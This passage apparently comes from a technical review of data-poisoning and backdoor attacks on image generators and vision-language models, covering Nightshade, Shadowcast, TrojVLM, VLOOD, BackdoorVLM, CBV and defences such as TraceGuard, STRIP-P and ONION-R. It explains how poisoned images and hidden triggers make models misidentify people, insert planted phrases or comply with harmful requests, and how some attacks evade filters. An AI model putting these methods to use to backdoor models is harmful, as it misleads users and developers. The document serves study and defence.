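The method also has trouble with small amounts of poison. When Li and colleagues varied the share of BadCLIP++ pairs, TraceGuard missed them at all four rates below 5%. An attacker who buys expired domains would normally control much less than that. On datasets with no poison, TraceGuard removed 5–10% of the pairs, and 20% when the data came from several sources. When an attacker knew the method and used just two wordings for the text-guided backdoor, TraceGuard removed only 12.7% of the poison, and the attack's success rate after filtering rose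 from 1.6% to 16.5%.

Defences that change the training also have drawbacks. In one of the TraceGuard tests, RoCLIP, which re-pairs images and captions during training, lowered the attack's success by 20.8 percentage points but also lowered clean performance by 59.0 points. TraceGuard lowered the attack's success by 19.8 points and clean performance by 0.5. *BadCLIP++* (2026), which introduced the attack of that name, reports that the SafeCLIP defence removes nearly all backdoors but has drawbacks that make it impractical.

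### Nightshade

Image generators also learn from scraped pictures and captions, and some artists poison their own work to discourage companies from using it without permission. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) at the University of Chicago built a tool for this called Nightshade. It needs no trigger, so a model trained on enough Nightshade images of dogs may draw a cat whenever a user asks for a dog.

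The attack works because the poisoned samples have to outweigh only the other images of the same subject, and even a large dataset has relatively few of those for most subjects. LAION-Aesthetic, a common training set, has 600 million image–text pairs, but only about 0.1% mention dogs and 0.05% mention dragons. More than 92% of the nouns in its captions appear with fewer than 240,000 images each.

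To poison "dog", Nightshade works in three steps:

1. It picks captions that are clearly about dogs, along with the real photographs they belong to.
2. It has an image generator make typical pictures of an unrelated subject, such as cats.
3. It changes each dog photograph $x$ slightly so that the generator's image encoder $F$ represents it like one of the cat pictures, $x^a$.

The last step minimises

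$$\|F(x+\delta)-F(x^a)\|^2+\alpha\,\max\big(0,\ \text{LPIPS}(\delta)-p\big)$$

LPIPS measures how visible the change $\delta$ is to a person, and $p$ is the largest LPIPS value that incurs no penalty. The method applies the feature collision from the Poison Frogs attack to an image generator. Shadowcast, the subject of the next section, uses the same idea against models that describe images.

Shan and colleagues needed 500 to 1,000 poisoned pairs when they used simple false captions, such as cat pictures labelled "dog". With Nightshade, 50 pairs succeeded 70–80% of the time, and 200 succeeded more than 84% of the time. An attack counts as successful if the generated picture shows something other than what the prompt described. When the attacker prepared the images on a different model from the victim's, 200 pairs still succeeded at least 72% of the time.

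These counts depend on how much clean data is mixed with the poison. Three of the four victims were existing models that the researchers updated with 100,000 new pairs. The fourth was trained from scratch on 1 million pairs, about 2,260 of them related to each subject on average. Attacking that model took poison equal to about 2% of the related clean data, or roughly 45 images, and the number grew in proportion to the clean data. The larger models were originally trained on an average of 986,000 images related to each subject. If the 2% held at that scale, poisoning such a model from the start would take about 20,000 images per subject.

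A patch backdoor needs about the same number of poisoned images regardless of the dataset's size, because no clean image contains the patch. Nightshade has to replace an association that the model also learns from clean images.

The damage spreads to related subjects. After 100 poisoned images of one subject, prompts for its closest relatives (such as "puppy" for "dog") failed 76% of the time, while prompts for distant subjects failed only 5% of the time. This makes it harder to avoid the poison by rewording the prompt. When the researchers poisoned 250 subjects with 100 images each, the model produced poor images even for subjects they had not targeted. However, those 25,000 poisoned images would make up a fifth of an update with 100,000 clean pairs.

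### Detecting and removing Nightshade

Shan and colleagues tested several defences. A filter that checks whether captions fit their pictures caught 89% of the pairs with false captions but only 47% of the Nightshade images, and it wrongly flagged 10% of the clean data. The Nightshade images it missed were enough for the attack to work. Replacing all captions with machine-written ones lowered the attack's success rate by less than 6 percentage points, because the captioning model still labelled a poisoned picture of a dog as a dog.

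Later tools look for the changes themselves. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes LightShed, which trains an autoencoder to reproduce only the pattern that a protection tool has added to a picture. If the reconstructed pattern contains enough information, measured by its entropy, LightShed flags the picture and subtracts the pattern. This works because such patterns are more regular than the pictures underneath. According to the paper, LightShed accurately reconstructs patterns like Nightshade's, even when an artist has combined several protections.

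LightShed is less effective against some other tools. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports a user study in which LightShed failed to remove the pattern added by Mist, a tool that protects artists against style copying. In 87–100% of comparisons, participants judged that pictures redrawn by GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, fit their subject better than LightShed's. These results for Mist may not apply to Nightshade, but they suggest that removing a protection no longer requires a specialised tool.

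Removing the poison from images undermines one of the main justifications for Nightshade. Shan and colleagues argued that even if companies learned to detect the poison, they would leave the poisoned images out of training, as the artists wanted. But a company that can remove the poison has no reason to leave the images out.

### Poisoning as protest

Artists downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in its first five days, according to Shan and colleagues. That figure measures interest in the tool, but not how many poisoned images reached a training set or whether they harmed a commercial model.

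TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes a growing online movement. Some supporters want to fill the web with misleading AI-generated content, and others discuss uploading deliberately corrupted information in the hope that future models will learn from it. The article gives no figures for the movement's size or any effect on a model.

TechRadar objects that large AI companies filter their data, so the poison may do more harm to specialised systems in hospitals, banks or government agencies, which are often trained on narrower datasets with fewer checks. Nightshade's results partly support this concern, since the attack needs fewer images when there is less clean data on the same subject. False text on the open web can also mislead human readers, even if no model is trained on it.

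## Doctored training images for a vision-language model: Shadowcast

A vision-language model (VLM) answers questions about pictures in sentences, so poisoning it can change its written answers as well as how it classifies images. In *Shadowcast*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a VLM on data that included 50 doctored photos of Joe Biden, each paired with text that correctly described Biden. The model then misidentified Donald Trump as Biden in more than 95% of the Trump photos they tested. The attack uses no trigger, so it affects users who ask ordinary questions about unaltered pictures.

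### How a picture becomes a sentence

A typical VLM has three parts. An image encoder $F$ turns the picture into numbers, a connector $A$ converts these into the form in which a language model represents words, and the language model writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers teach the parts to work together by visual instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on pictures paired with questions and good answers. For a picture $x$, a question $q$ and an answer made of the tokens $t_1, t_2, \dots$, the loss is

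$$\ell=-\sum_{k}\log p\big(t_k\mid A(F(x)),\,q,\,t_1,\dots,t_{k-1}\big)$$

Training lowers this loss by making each token of the given answer more likely. Developers usually freeze the encoder at this stage and train only the other parts, as Xu and colleagues did.

The language model receives $A(F(x))$ and never the pixels. If two pictures have the same features, it has no way to tell them apart.

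### Making a poisoned pair

Shadowcast aims to make a model describe one concept, such as Trump, as another, such as Biden. Xu and colleagues call the first the original concept and the second the destination concept. They make each poisoned pair from a real photo of the destination concept, $x_d$.

Shadowcast produces the text first. A VLM describes the photo in detail, and GPT-3.5-turbo, a language model from OpenAI, rewrites the description to emphasise the destination concept. The rewriting matters because a description of a salad may list the vegetables without mentioning that they are healthy.

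The attacker then picks a photo $x_o$ of the original concept and looks for a poisoned image $x_p$ that solves

$$\min_{x_p}\ \|F(x_p)-F(x_o)\|_2\quad\text{where}\quad\|x_p-x_d\|_\infty\le\tfrac{8}{255}$$

This is the feature collision of the Poison Frogs attack, with each pixel's change limited to 8 on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. The search takes 2,000 small steps per image, or about 86 seconds on one graphics card, so 50 images take a little over an hour.

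A person who checks the doctored example sees a picture of Biden with a text about Biden, but the language model receives that text with nearly the same numbers from the encoder as it would for a picture of Trump. If the encoder is frozen, training on the pair therefore has almost the same effect as training on a photo of Trump with a false caption. The Poison Frogs attack targeted one particular image, whereas Shadowcast pairs many Biden photos with many Trump photos at random. The model in effect learns from a varied set of mislabelled Trump photos, which explains why it also misidentifies Trump in new photos.

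Nightshade's poisoned images have the same structure, but a VLM goes from features to text, the reverse of an image generator. A dog picture doctored to resemble a cat would therefore teach a VLM to call cats dogs. As with Nightshade, people whose data is used for training can use such poison to protect themselves, and *DP^2-VL* (2026) proposes it for private photo collections.

### Two false identifications

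In the main experiments, Xu and colleagues attacked the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, an open VLM. They fine-tuned it for one pass through 3,500 clean pairs of images and detailed descriptions, plus 5 to 200 poisoned pairs. They collected the attack photos through Google's image search, with about 200 of each concept for making the poison and another 200 of each original concept for testing.

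| Original concept | Destination concept | Question in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | Joe Biden | Who is this person? |
| Check engine light | Low fuel light | What does this warning light mean? |
| Junk food | Healthy, nutritious food | Is the food in the image healthy? |
| Children playing video games | Activities good for physical health | Is this activity good for physical health? |

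The first two tasks are label attacks, in which the attacker wants the model to give the wrong name. An attack counts as successful if the answer mentions the destination concept but not the original one. With 30 poisoned pairs, less than 1% of the number of clean pairs, the attack success rate was over 60%. With 50 pairs (1.4%), it was over 95% for Trump and over 80% for the warning light.

The poisoned models scored about as well as the clean one on VizWiz and GQA, two standard tests of answering questions about pictures. The attack still worked when Xu and colleagues asked about each concept in three different ways.

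### Persuasion attacks

In the other two tasks, which Xu and colleagues call persuasion attacks, the attacker aims to make the model describe the picture misleadingly. When asked whether a hamburger with fries was healthy, one poisoned model answered yes and described fresh vegetables, including broccoli, and a protein-rich meat. Another model described video games as good for hand-eye coordination, reflexes and motor skills.

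A search for fixed words cannot score such answers, so GPT-3.5-turbo judged whether each one matched the destination concept. It agreed with human raters 99% of the time on 270 answers per task. The raters also scored the answers from 1 to 5 for coherence and for relevance to the picture. The poisoned models' answers stayed coherent and mostly relevant, with a small drop for junk food, possibly because the model sometimes defended the meal by inventing healthy ingredients such as broccoli.

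These ratings are only weak evidence that the answers would persuade anyone. Xu and colleagues told raters to ignore whether an answer was factually right about the destination concept, and the study did not measure whether readers changed their minds. Eleven people filled in the 18 surveys. The example for calibrating raters in the published sample survey mistakenly pairs the question about physical activity with answers about food, and recommends full marks for the coherence of several of them.

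The success rates for video games should also be compared with the clean model's rate, since it already described the games as good for physical health in about 50% of the test images. If a poisoned model did so 90% of the time, the poison would account for only 40 percentage points. Xu and colleagues reasonably see the result as evidence that the attack works on subjects about which a model starts out neutral, but that starting point makes this task much easier than getting a model to identify Trump as Biden.

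The "junk food" category was also narrow. The search terms were "hamburger" and "hamburger and fries", so the experiment shows that the model misdescribed burger meals, but not whether it would do the same with other junk food.

### Other models, cropping and compression

An attacker who does not know the victim's encoder has to use a surrogate. Xu and colleagues made poisoned images with two other VLMs, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-v2, and used the images to poison LLaVA-1.5. The three models have different encoders, connectors and language models. The attack became less effective, but its success rate still rose steadily with the number of poisoned pairs, except on the junk-food task with images made on MiniGPT-v2.

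They also attacked MiniGPT-v2 itself. When they made the images with its own encoder, about 50 poisoned pairs gave an attack success rate above 50% on all four tasks. For the video-game task, that rate means little without the clean model's score.

Two common ways of processing images might have destroyed the pixel changes:

- **Random resizing and cropping during training.** The attack remained effective on all four tasks, and it improved when the attacker applied the same operations while making the poison.
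- **JPEG compression of all training images.** The attack remained effective on three of the four tasks. Taking compression into account when making the images raised the success rate in most cases.

Neither was designed as a defence against poisoning. Xu and colleagues tested no such defences and list this as a limitation. They point out that methods built for image classifiers may not suit the loss functions and computing requirements of VLMs.

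### A small dataset and a frozen encoder

Every experiment used the same 3,500 clean pairs, so the results don't show whether the attack needs a fixed number of poisoned pairs (about 50) or a fixed share of the data (about 1.4%). In a fine-tuning set of 500,000 pairs, 50 would be 0.01%, while 1.4% would be about 7,000. The number of clean pairs about the same subject probably matters more than either, because Shadowcast, like Nightshade, has to counteract correct examples. A set of 3,500 general pictures is unlikely to contain many of Trump.

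The frozen encoder also helps the attacker. In the Poison Frogs experiments, training the whole network undid a single collision, and a developer who trains a VLM's encoder during fine-tuning might undo Shadowcast's collisions too. Xu and colleagues did not test this, so their results apply most directly to developers who keep a public encoder unchanged.

### Filtering the poisoned pairs

In their tests of the TraceGuard filter, Li and colleagues reproduced Shadowcast with an attack success rate of 97.2%. They used the same 3,500 clean pairs, so their result confirms the attack only at that dataset size. They then applied several defences, including RobustIT, from *Robust Anti-Backdoor Instruction Tuning in LVLMs* (2025), which changes the fine-tuning instead of removing data. It adds two training penalties, one concerned with the diversity of inputs and the other with anomalous activations.

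| Defence | Poisoned pairs removed (%) | Clean pairs removed (%) | Change in ASR (points) | Change in clean performance (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0 | 5.2 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| VDC | 14.0 | 23.4 | −0.2 | +1.7 |
| Detect-CLIP | 50.0 | 5.0 | +0.5 | +0.8 |
| RobustIT | does not filter | does not filter | −89.5 | −13.7 |
| TraceGuard | 100 | 7.4 | −97.0 | −18.8 |

CLIPScore and VDC did badly because Shadowcast's texts match their images. The poisoned pairs had slightly lower CLIP scores than clean ones on average, but few were among the lowest 5%. Detect-CLIP, which looks for pairs in unusual neighbourhoods of feature space, removed half the poisoned pairs without weakening the attack. A filter therefore has to find nearly all the poisoned pairs to be useful here.

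TraceGuard's most useful signal against Shadowcast was what Li and colleagues call neighbour disagreement. Start from one pair, move to a pair with a similar picture, and from there to a pair with a similar text. Then start again and take the two steps in the opposite order. When a picture and its text belong to the same subject, both routes tend to lead to the same pairs. If $P_x$ and $P_y$ hold the probabilities of moving between pairs by picture and by text, the disagreement for pair $i$ is

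$$D(i)=\big\|(P_xP_y)_i-(P_yP_x)_i\big\|_2$$

where the subscript picks out row $i$ of each product. A cut-off on this measure that wrongly flagged 5% of clean pairs caught 90% of the poisoned ones.

Li and colleagues also made weaker versions of the attack with the same number of poisoned pairs. At 55% of the original strength, the ASR was 55%, and at 20% it was 10%. The poisoned pairs were easier to tell from clean ones when the attack was stronger, which suggests that an attacker cannot hide them from this measure just by doctoring the images more gently.

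Both defences that stopped the attack also greatly reduced clean performance. With TraceGuard it fell by 18.8 points, although the filter removed only 7.4% of the clean pairs. The filter's mistakes may not be the main cause. On MP-Nav, a 2025 attack that chooses its concepts and images more carefully, clean accuracy fell from 88.3% to 74.2% with TraceGuard. It fell to 71.2% when Li and colleagues used the true labels to remove the poison and removed as many pairs in total as TraceGuard had. These figures come from one training run each, but they suggest that even a perfect filter would have lowered performance on this small dataset.

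The older filters CLIPScore and VDC did even worse against MP-Nav, finding none of its poisoned pairs. TraceGuard found all of them, even when an attacker who knew the method varied the wording of the target texts.

### Poisoned preferences in newer models

Fine-tuning on good answers is often followed by training on preferences. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), each example has a picture, a question, a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$. The model $\pi$ learns to favour the preferred answer more strongly than a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally a copy of itself from before this training:

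$$\ell=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the function $1/(1+e^{-z})$, and $\beta$ scales the difference.

In *DPOison-VL*, Jian and Yang (2026) poisoned this stage by changing only the pictures. Their first task reuses the Shadowcast photos. Each poisoned example shows Biden, with "Biden" as the preferred answer and "Trump" as the rejected one, so every preference looks correct to a person. The training is meant to make the model call Trump "Biden". The other two tasks are meant to make it call red cars blue and red traffic lights green.

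The method replaces feature collision with gradient matching, as in *Witches' Brew*. For photos of Trump, Jian and Yang measure how much more likely the model is to give the correct answer than the false one. They adjust the pixels of the Biden photos so that a training step on those photos shrinks this margin, and keep the examples with the largest estimated effect. This method requires the weights of the whole starting model, whereas Shadowcast requires only an encoder. The limit on pixel changes is again 8/255.

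On Qwen3-VL-2B, a recent open model, the results were:

| ASR (%) | Trump called Biden, 2% poison | Red car called blue, 5% poison | Red light called green, 2% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixel changes | 2.5 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Feature collision | 12.5 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Gradient matching | 79.8 | 66.5 | 98.0 |
| Swapped preferences on clean target photos | 83.8 | 64.0 | 98.5 |

The random changes serve as a control for the first task, where every poisoned example rewards "Biden" over "Trump". Their ASR of 2.5% rules out the possibility that the model learned to answer "Biden" for everyone. Larger models were not consistently safer. Qwen3-VL-8B was more vulnerable than the 2B version on the car task and less vulnerable on the traffic-light task.

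The model and the kind of training both differ from Shadowcast's, so the poor result for feature collision is not a failed replication. Jian and Yang suggest that feature collision works badly because answers carry finer distinctions than class labels. That explanation is hard to reconcile with Shadowcast's success on the same people with free-text answers. If a doctored Biden photo had the same features as a photo of Trump, training on it would be equivalent to training on a Trump photo with swapped preferences, which had an ASR of 83.8%. Feature collision's lower ASR suggests that the collisions were incomplete on the newer model or did not last through its training, though the comparison does not show which.

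## Hidden triggers in models that describe images

A backdoored image classifier gives a wrong label when an image contains the trigger. A vision-language model writes sentences, so the attacker has more possible payloads. The model might add a web address to a correct caption, refuse to answer, or describe a different picture. Shadowcast changes what a model writes about ordinary photos of the subject the attacker chose, whereas a backdoored model answers normally unless a trigger appears in the picture or the question.

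Free text is harder to score than a label. Researchers often count an attack as successful if the target phrase appears in the output. A model that answers every triggered picture with only that phrase therefore has an attack success rate of 100%, although any user would notice the problem. For this reason, researchers also measure how well the rest of the text fits the picture. A common measure for captions is CIDEr, which compares a caption's word sequences with those in captions written by people and gives more weight to rarer sequences. Good models score above 100 on some datasets.

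### TrojVLM: a planted phrase in an accurate caption

In *TrojVLM*, Lyu, Pang and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model insert a fixed phrase into an otherwise accurate description. They assumed an attacker who controls the training data and the training procedure. They mainly attacked BLIP-2, an open vision-language model, and trained only the connector between its image encoder and its language model.

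Each poisoned example had a patch of 20 × 20 pixels on the picture, covering less than 0.8% of its area, and the target text inserted at a random place in the correct caption or answer. The question stayed the same. The three targets tested were the word "banana", a sentence boasting about the attack, and a web address.

The training loss has two terms. The first is the usual language-modelling loss, which teaches the model both the ordinary captions and the ones with the phrase in them. TrojVLM averages this loss separately over the two kinds of example and adds the results:

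$$L_{\text{LM}}=L_{\text{clean}}+L_{\text{poison}}$$

The poisoned examples, however few, therefore count as much in total as the clean ones. Someone who only supplies data cannot change the weighting this way.

The second term, called semantic preservation, is meant to keep the rest of the sentence sensible. A language model represents each word by a list of numbers, its embedding, and related words tend to have similar embeddings. If $\hat e_i$ is the embedding the model predicts at position $i$ and $e_i$ is that of the correct word, the term for a text of $N$ words is

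$$L_{\text{SP}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\hat e_i\cdot e_i}{\|\hat e_i\|\,\|e_i\|}$$

If the correct word is "dog" and the model gives it a probability of 60%, the language-modelling loss is the same whether the other 40% goes to "puppy" or to "spoon". The second term favours "puppy", whose embedding is closer to that of "dog". Without this term, the model sometimes repeated the target text or wrote nonsense such as "eating a spoon".

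Lyu and colleagues compared TrojVLM with older attacks on triggered pictures from Flickr8k, a collection of captioned photographs. They removed the target text before computing the CIDEr score.

| Attack on BLIP-2 | ASR (%) | CIDEr, triggered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 98.0 | 101.5 |
| Blended pattern | 100 | 4.5 |
| Shadowcast, adapted | 100 | 3.9 |
| TrojVLM, sentence as target | 97.9 | 114.3 |

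A BLIP-2 model without a backdoor scored 113.5 on clean pictures, so TrojVLM's captions were about as good as normal ones. The blended pattern and the adapted Shadowcast had perfect success rates but removed almost all of the description. TrojVLM's attack success rate was between 97.5% and 99.7% across all captioning and question-answering tests on BLIP-2.

The semantic preservation term contributed less than its prominence in the paper suggests. When the researchers trained with the first term alone, the CIDEr score on triggered Flickr8k pictures fell by 2.3 to 5.9 points and the ASR fell by at most 1.5 percentage points, so ordinary training on captions that contain the phrase produces most of the attack's effect.

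The patch alone is enough to make the model produce the phrase. BLIP-2 divides a picture into small pieces. When the researchers kept only the 1% of pieces that contained the trigger and set the others to zero, the attack success rate (ASR) stayed high.

### VLOOD: the same aim without the original data

An attacker who adds a backdoor to a public model and republishes it may not have its original training data. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes this as a practical constraint on attackers. Lyu, Yao and colleagues designed an attack called VLOOD for this case in *Backdooring Vision-Language Models with Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024). It uses 3,000 clean and 3,000 poisoned image-text pairs from a different source than the victim's task data.

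Training on unfamiliar data can make a model worse at its original task, which might alert the user. VLOOD therefore adds three parts to the language-modelling loss:

- **Clean knowledge preservation** compares the model with an untouched copy of itself. It penalises the model if its word probabilities for clean pictures move away from the copy's, so the copy stands in for the missing training data.
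- **Conceptual consistency preservation** applies to the poisoned examples. Like TrojVLM's second term, it keeps the embeddings of the predicted words close to those of the correct ones, so that the caption still describes the picture.
- **A changing weight** moves the emphasis between clean and poisoned examples during training, so that neither goal crowds out the other.

Lyu and colleagues tested VLOOD against Spectral Signatures and Beatrix, two methods that look for unusual features or activations. The attack success rate was still 99.9% after each. Spectral Signatures was poorly suited to the task because it searches the training images one class at a time, and captions don't divide into classes.

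### Five payloads at a poisoning rate of 1%

TrojVLM and VLOOD both require control of the training. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) mainly tests what an attacker can do by supplying data. It compares 12 attacks on two open models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with 20,000 clean examples from three datasets of captions, questions and dialogues. About 200 poisoned examples give a poisoning rate of about 1%. The benchmark has five kinds of payload:

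| Payload | What the model should do when triggered | How the benchmark counts success |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted refusal | Refuse to answer | Output matches a fixed refusal |
| Malicious injection | Answer normally, then add a phrase | Output ends with the exact phrase |
| Jailbreak | Comply with a harmful request | Output opens with a phrase of agreement |
| Concept substitution | Call a car a banana | "Banana" appears in place of "car" |
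| Perceptual hijack | Describe the Mona Lisa, whatever the picture shows | Output names the main subject of the painting |

The jailbreak score depends on the opening words and does not measure whether the rest of the answer would help anyone do harm.

Three of the attacks put the trigger in the text, five in the image, and four in both. The results for four of them at 1% were:

| ASR (%), LLaVA / Qwen | Refusal | Injection | Jailbreak | Substitution | Hijack |
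|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word in the question | 100 / 99.9 | 100 / 100 | 99.7 / 100 | 73.0 / 77.5 | 98.4 / 99.0 |
| Small image patch | 0 / 5.2 | 0 / 0 | 32.3 / 37.2 | 17.1 / 19.9 | 0.6 / 3.0 |
| Picture blended over the image | 97.3 / 64.3 | 93.5 / 29.9 | 95.4 / 69.0 | 70.2 / 36.3 | 93.8 / 72.2 |
| Rare word and patch together | 100 / 100 | 99.2 / 99.9 | 99.9 / 99.6 | 77.5 / 38.8 | 98.7 / 98.5 |

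Every attack that used text succeeded at least 96% of the time on each payload it was tested on, except concept substitution, where success ranged from 18% to 78%. A fixed refusal or phrase is the same for every input, but to replace "car" with "banana", the model has to change only that word, wherever it would appear in the answer.

Most of the patch's apparent success at jailbreaking is not due to the trigger. The same LLaVA model complied with 32.3% of harmful requests when the patch was present and 26.1% when it was absent.

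The poisoned models answered ordinary questions nearly as well as the original models did before any fine-tuning. LLaVA's score fell from 76.7 to about 75.2 and Qwen's from 83.1 to about 81.7. Fine-tuning is a more likely cause of the drop than the poison, because scores fell by about the same amount in patch attacks that failed completely.

### Why words work better than patches

In the attacks with two triggers, the effect usually came entirely from the word. In the attack that made LLaVA refuse requests, a rare word and a patch together succeeded 100% of the time, as did the word alone, but the patch alone never did. *BackdoorVLM* attributes this to these models being more sensitive to written instructions than to visual features.

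An attacker can try to make a backdoor require both a trigger word and a trigger patch by adding training examples that contain only one of them and have normal answers. This worked well for VL-Trojan, an attack that optimises its word and patch. In tests on LLaVA's refusals, the word alone then succeeded only 9.3% of the time, while the two triggers together succeeded 98.8% of the time. It worked badly for a simpler attack that combines a rare word with a noise patch. The added examples cut that attack's success rate at jailbreaking LLaVA with both triggers present from 99.9% to 24.0%.

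The test also put the patch at a disadvantage, because the patch was a square of random noise at a different place in each picture and only about 200 pictures were poisoned. As in Carlini and Terzis's experiments on CLIP, a randomly placed patch worked better with more poisoned images. At a poisoning rate of 5%, or about 1,000 examples, the patch succeeded on LLaVA 99.3% of the time for refusals, 95.5% for injections and 97.1% for jailbreaks.

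The main tests kept the image encoder frozen, so it could not adapt its features to the patch. The patch could affect the language model only through those features, whereas a rare word reaches the language model directly. At a 5% poisoning rate, training the encoder as well raised the patch's success at perceptual hijacking from 59.5% to 98.4%.

Text triggers have a higher success rate, but image triggers may be more dangerous when the attacker wants to harm other users. Someone who wants to jailbreak a model can type a text trigger themselves. To harm other users with one, the attacker has to get them to type it or choose words they are likely to write anyway. An image trigger can be in a picture that a user uploads without knowing what it contains.

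### STRIP-P: disturbing the picture

*BackdoorVLM* largely leaves defences to later work. In *Phantasia*, Tran and Nguyen (2026) adapted two older defences to VLMs and concluded that existing backdoors are much easier to detect than researchers had thought.

The first, STRIP-P, extends STRIP, which blends an image with others and checks whether a classifier keeps giving the same label. A VLM has no short list of labels, so Tran and Nguyen use the perplexity of its answers instead. For an answer of $N$ words $s_1,\dots,s_N$, the perplexity is

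$$\text{PPL}(s)=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(s_i\mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})\Big)$$

If a language model gives every word a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Unusual text has a higher perplexity.

STRIP-P blends the suspect picture half and half with each of five other pictures. The model is given the same question about each blend, and STRIP-P computes the perplexity of its five answers. If the suspect picture is clean, the answers should change depending on which picture is blended in. If a trigger makes the model repeat one sentence, the perplexity should hardly change from one answer to the next.

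The paper describes the test in two ways that do not agree. The main text says that it measures the variance of the perplexity, but the published algorithm takes the average. An invented example shows why this matters:

| Picture | Perplexity of the five answers | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15, 40, 90, 25, 60 | 46 | 714 |
| Triggered, fluent fixed sentence | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 20 | 0 |
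| Triggered, odd fixed sentence | 300, 300, 300, 300, 300 | 300 | 0 |

The variance reveals both fixed sentences. A test that looks for a low average would catch the fluent one and miss the odd one.

Tran and Nguyen report that STRIP-P separated nearly all poisoned pictures from clean ones for two earlier attacks, AnyDoor and Shadowcast. They show this in charts and give no false-alarm rate. Neither attack is a typical backdoor. AnyDoor optimises a change to the image at the time of use and does not need to poison the training data. Shadowcast, as Xu and colleagues designed it, has no trigger.

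### Shadowcast with a trigger it never had

Tran and Nguyen list Shadowcast's trigger as "noise" but do not explain how they added a trigger to the attack. In the original attack, a picture of Donald Trump blended with other pictures should produce varied answers, just as a clean picture would, so STRIP-P has no obvious way to detect it. The reported result applies only to the modified version.

Other comparisons have the same problem, so their figures are not a good measure of Shadowcast, the attack that Xu and colleagues published. In the TrojVLM tests, it appears as an attack on triggered pictures, with an ASR of up to 100%. *BackdoorVLM* kept it free of triggers, and it scored 0% on both models. The task there was to make the models describe cars as bananas, and the paper attributes the failure to Shadowcast being designed for concepts from similar domains, such as two politicians. The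 clean training data probably also included correctly captioned cars, which would weaken the attack.

### ONION-R: deleting the planted words

STRIP-P is less suited to TrojVLM, whose captions still describe the picture and so should vary when it changes. Tran and Nguyen used a second defence for such attacks. The original ONION (2021) looks for trigger words in the text a user sends to a language model. Their version, ONION-R, looks for planted words in the model's output. It gives word $i$ the score

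$$F_i=\text{PPL}(s)-\text{PPL}(s\text{ without word }i)$$

A large positive score means that the sentence becomes much more natural without the word. The original method removes single words, but the words of a planted phrase can support one another. Removing "backdoor" from "bad model with backdoor injection" still leaves four words that don't belong in the caption. ONION-R therefore repeats the process. Suppose a model outputs "a dog bad model with backdoor injection runs on grass", with a perplexity of 400:

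1. Removing "backdoor" lowers the perplexity most, to 250, so ONION-R deletes it.
2. Of the remaining words, "bad" has the highest score. Without it, the perplexity is 150.
3. Deleting "injection" lowers it to 80. The threshold is 100, so the search stops.
4. ONION-R deletes whatever is left between the first and last words it removed, here "model with".

The caption is now "a dog runs on grass". The search also stops if the scores all have the same sign, which Tran and Nguyen say is typical of ordinary sentences. They used LLaMA-2, an open language model, to compute the perplexity.

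| ASR (%) | Without ONION-R | With ONION-R |
|---|---|---|
| TrojVLM | 98.2 | 1.8 |
| VLOOD | 93.2 | 2.9 |

These are large reductions for a defence that needs neither the training data nor the model's weights, but they may partly reflect the scoring. The TrojVLM paper counts only exact matches of the target text, so an attack fails if the filter deletes even one word of it. Tran and Nguyen also don't report how often ONION-R deletes correct words from ordinary captions. A caption that names a rare bird or a foreign town could have a high perplexity without any attack.

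The phrases in these tests were also easy to detect. The published algorithm leaves any output with a perplexity below 100 unchanged, so a fluent advertisement at the end of a caption might not be removed. ONION-R also leaves the backdoor in the model, so the user has to keep filtering every output.

Tran and Nguyen also show that outputs adapted to each picture can escape both tests if they have the form the task requires.

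### Backdoors with unchanged captions

Most backdoor attacks on vision-language models pair a picture containing the trigger with altered text, which a person checking the data might notice. *CBV* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that changes only the pictures. It makes a model describe people as dogs when the trigger is present.

The trigger is a faint pattern that works on any picture. It is optimised to disturb how CLIP, the surrogate model, matches images with text. For the poisoned examples, a diffusion model (a type of image generator) redraws part of a clean picture so that CLIP represents it more like a picture with the trigger. The caption stays the same. Redrawing only the most important region keeps odd marks out of the background, where they would be easier to see.

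This attack is related to the feature collisions in Poison Frogs. To make changes hard to notice, earlier attacks keep each pixel close to its original value, while Guo and colleagues want a picture that looks natural by itself, even if it differs from the original. Their poisoned pictures averaged 0.71 on SSIM, a measure of similarity on which identical pictures score 1. A person may find nothing wrong with a poisoned picture alone but could spot the difference by comparing it with the original.

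With 5% of the data poisoned, the results on four models were:

| Model | ASR, captions (%) | CIDEr, clean model | CIDEr, CBV | ASR, questions (%) | Accuracy, clean model (%) | Accuracy, CBV (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 85.8 | 131.2 | 121.1 | 84.9 | 78.2 | 74.9 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 83.8 | 119.6 | 112.2 | 85.9 | 77.1 | 75.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 84.1 | 140.3 | 136.7 | 83.6 | 80.3 | 79.4 |
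| InstructBLIP | 87.7 | 132.4 | 131.3 | 85.6 | 79.8 | 76.9 |

Five older clean-label attacks, including *Narcissus*, succeeded only about 5–15% of the time in the same tests. Guo and colleagues suggest that these attacks carry enough information to change a class label but not a detailed description. They also say CBV causes almost no loss of normal performance. This fits InstructBLIP's captions better than LLaVA's, whose CIDEr score fell by 10 points. On LLaVA, a poisoning rate of 2% gave an ASR of about 60%, and 4% gave nearly 80%.

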